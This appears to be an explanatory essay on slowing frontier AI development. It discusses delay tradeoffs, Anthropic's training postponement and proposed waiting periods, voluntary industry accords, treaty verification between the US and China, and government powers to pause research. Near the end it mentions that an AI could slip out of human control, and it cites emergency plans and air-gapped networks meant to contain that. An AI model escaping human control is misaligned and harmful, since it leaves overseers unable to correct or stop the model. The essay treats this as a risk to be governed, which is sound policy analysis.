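Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers the interests of people alive today, some of whom would die during a delay. A simple calculation, not Bostrom's, illustrates the tradeoff. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI could prevent all those deaths and a catastrophe would kill everyone, a year of delay would save lives on balance among people alive today only if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

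In Gan's scenario, the first year of delay lowers the risk by 35 percentage points. Even if the risk at full speed were only 5%, removing the same proportion of the hazard would lower it by about three points. But if safety research were a tenth as productive, a year's delay would lower the 5% risk by about half a point, and waiting would cause more deaths than it prevented. The calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests favour waiting. It also assumes that AI would produce medicine that prevents every death, which is unlikely, so it probably overstates the deaths caused by delay.

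### What the companies have agreed to

Amodei's September essay proposed slowing the whole industry in three steps. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed only to the first, letting independent evaluators work inside the company. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require an exemption from US antitrust law. In the third, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

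The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposed slowdown, but governments did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

Employees also signed a letter supporting the pacing of AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it. Most of the signatories still want better chatbots and faster science, but not superintelligence in 2027.

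Until November, companies mostly slowed down after something had gone wrong, as when OpenAI paused training in August and September. Amodei wrote in a second essay on 30 November that no incident had prompted Anthropic's latest delay. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work is not ready. Anthropic says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff moved to safety work.

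In Gan's scenario, if every company paused for six weeks at the start of the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 71%. Six weeks is slightly less than the 47 days Anthropic took to revise its diagnosis of the breaches it found in July.

Amodei's other measure, a wait before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, could matter more. Anthropic will wait 14 days, and he wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90. The wait sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, so it slows progress most when progress is fastest. The table shows Chan and colleagues' 17-month schedule with the wait added to each doubling of software quality.

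| Wait before each new model can do research | First doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
| 14 days | 5.0 months | 1.0 month | 21 months |
| 60 days | 6.5 months | 2.5 months | 35 months |
| 90 days | 7.5 months | 3.5 months | 44 months |

This assumes that each doubling needs exactly one new model and that research stops during the wait. The company would actually continue its research with older models, so the delay would probably be shorter. But even the 14-day wait makes the last doubling take about twice as long, and that is when people would have the least time to correct a fault.

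Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company had already told investors about the delay in October, and it kept releasing products during the autumn. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. These are fair criticisms of a voluntary promise, but they would be weaker against a legal requirement with inspectors. The exemption also has a purpose, because a wait that also stopped safety research would waste much of the time gained.

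Even the evaluators have less access than Amodei promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies are not giving them the same access as an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that companies could technically comply with a requirement to publish risk assessments while revealing little.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each company would gain as much from speed as before. In the model, if audits led every company to put 25% of its computing power into safety, the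 companies would also race faster, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%.

Some critics doubt that there is anything to slow down. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who thinks AI companies have joined a "hype train" about self-improving AI. Commercial motives are a good reason to distrust a company's claims about its own models, but a weaker reason to dismiss METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, since METR took no payment for the work.

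### Rivals and verification

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because an authoritarian state might then develop the most powerful AI first. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan estimates how long a leading country could safely pause. If the leader stopped, a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes.

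If the leading country slows down alone, the risk to the world could rise. In Gan's model, a monthly limit on danger makes the leader's AI safer but delays it most near the end of development. A follower that keeps racing then catches up when both countries have very capable systems.

A pause by both countries avoids this problem but becomes harder to sustain. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts its research can close the gap faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. As it falls, each side has to watch the other more closely, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last for 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would have no reason to start. These durations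 depend on invented values for what each country stands to gain.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, and from 2035 they pause for five years with AI at the level of top human experts. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres. The pause would have to last about three times as long as the agreement in Gan's example. Since growing computing power weakens such an agreement, the two countries would probably have to limit new chips as well.

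Sources disagree on whether inspectors could do this job. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises Amodei for comparing his speed limit to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Gan, by contrast, cites research suggesting that inspectors can monitor computing power and distinguish training from ordinary use. Both can be right, because Gan's rules and Plan A depend on inspectors inside the data centres. The main difficulty is persuading rival governments to let them in.

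The New Indian Express also describes a model by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of an AI race between two countries. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. This outcome ends if the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it loses access to chips. If the model is right, sharing evidence of dangerous AI behaviour with China might do more to slow development than the export controls Amodei supports.

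### Preparing before progress speeds up

Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare in advance, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. A law that takes two years to pass would come after the 17-month schedule had ended.

The first proposal is to let governments see what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their spending between people and computing power, and any incidents involving their internal systems. Independent inspectors might also work inside the companies, as they already do at American nuclear power plants. Existing reporting laws either cover internal AI research poorly or do not specify what companies must report.

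Governments would also need ways to slow companies down. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, and procedures for pausing particular research jobs in a data centre. Some automated research might have to run on networks with no outside connection. They recommend preparing for failure with emergency plans for a loss of control and war games that simulate an intelligence explosion.

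Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse these powers, using badly designed rules to hold back every company except a favoured one. That company would then have the most capable AI and a powerful ally, giving it the kind of unchecked power they also fear from an intelligence explosion. A uniform rule, such as the same waiting period for everyone, gives officials less room for favouritism than a licence they can grant or refuse case by case. Chan and colleagues also want citizens to have access to AI that helps them detect and challenge a government's abuses. Like the emergency plans, such safeguards can take years to establish.
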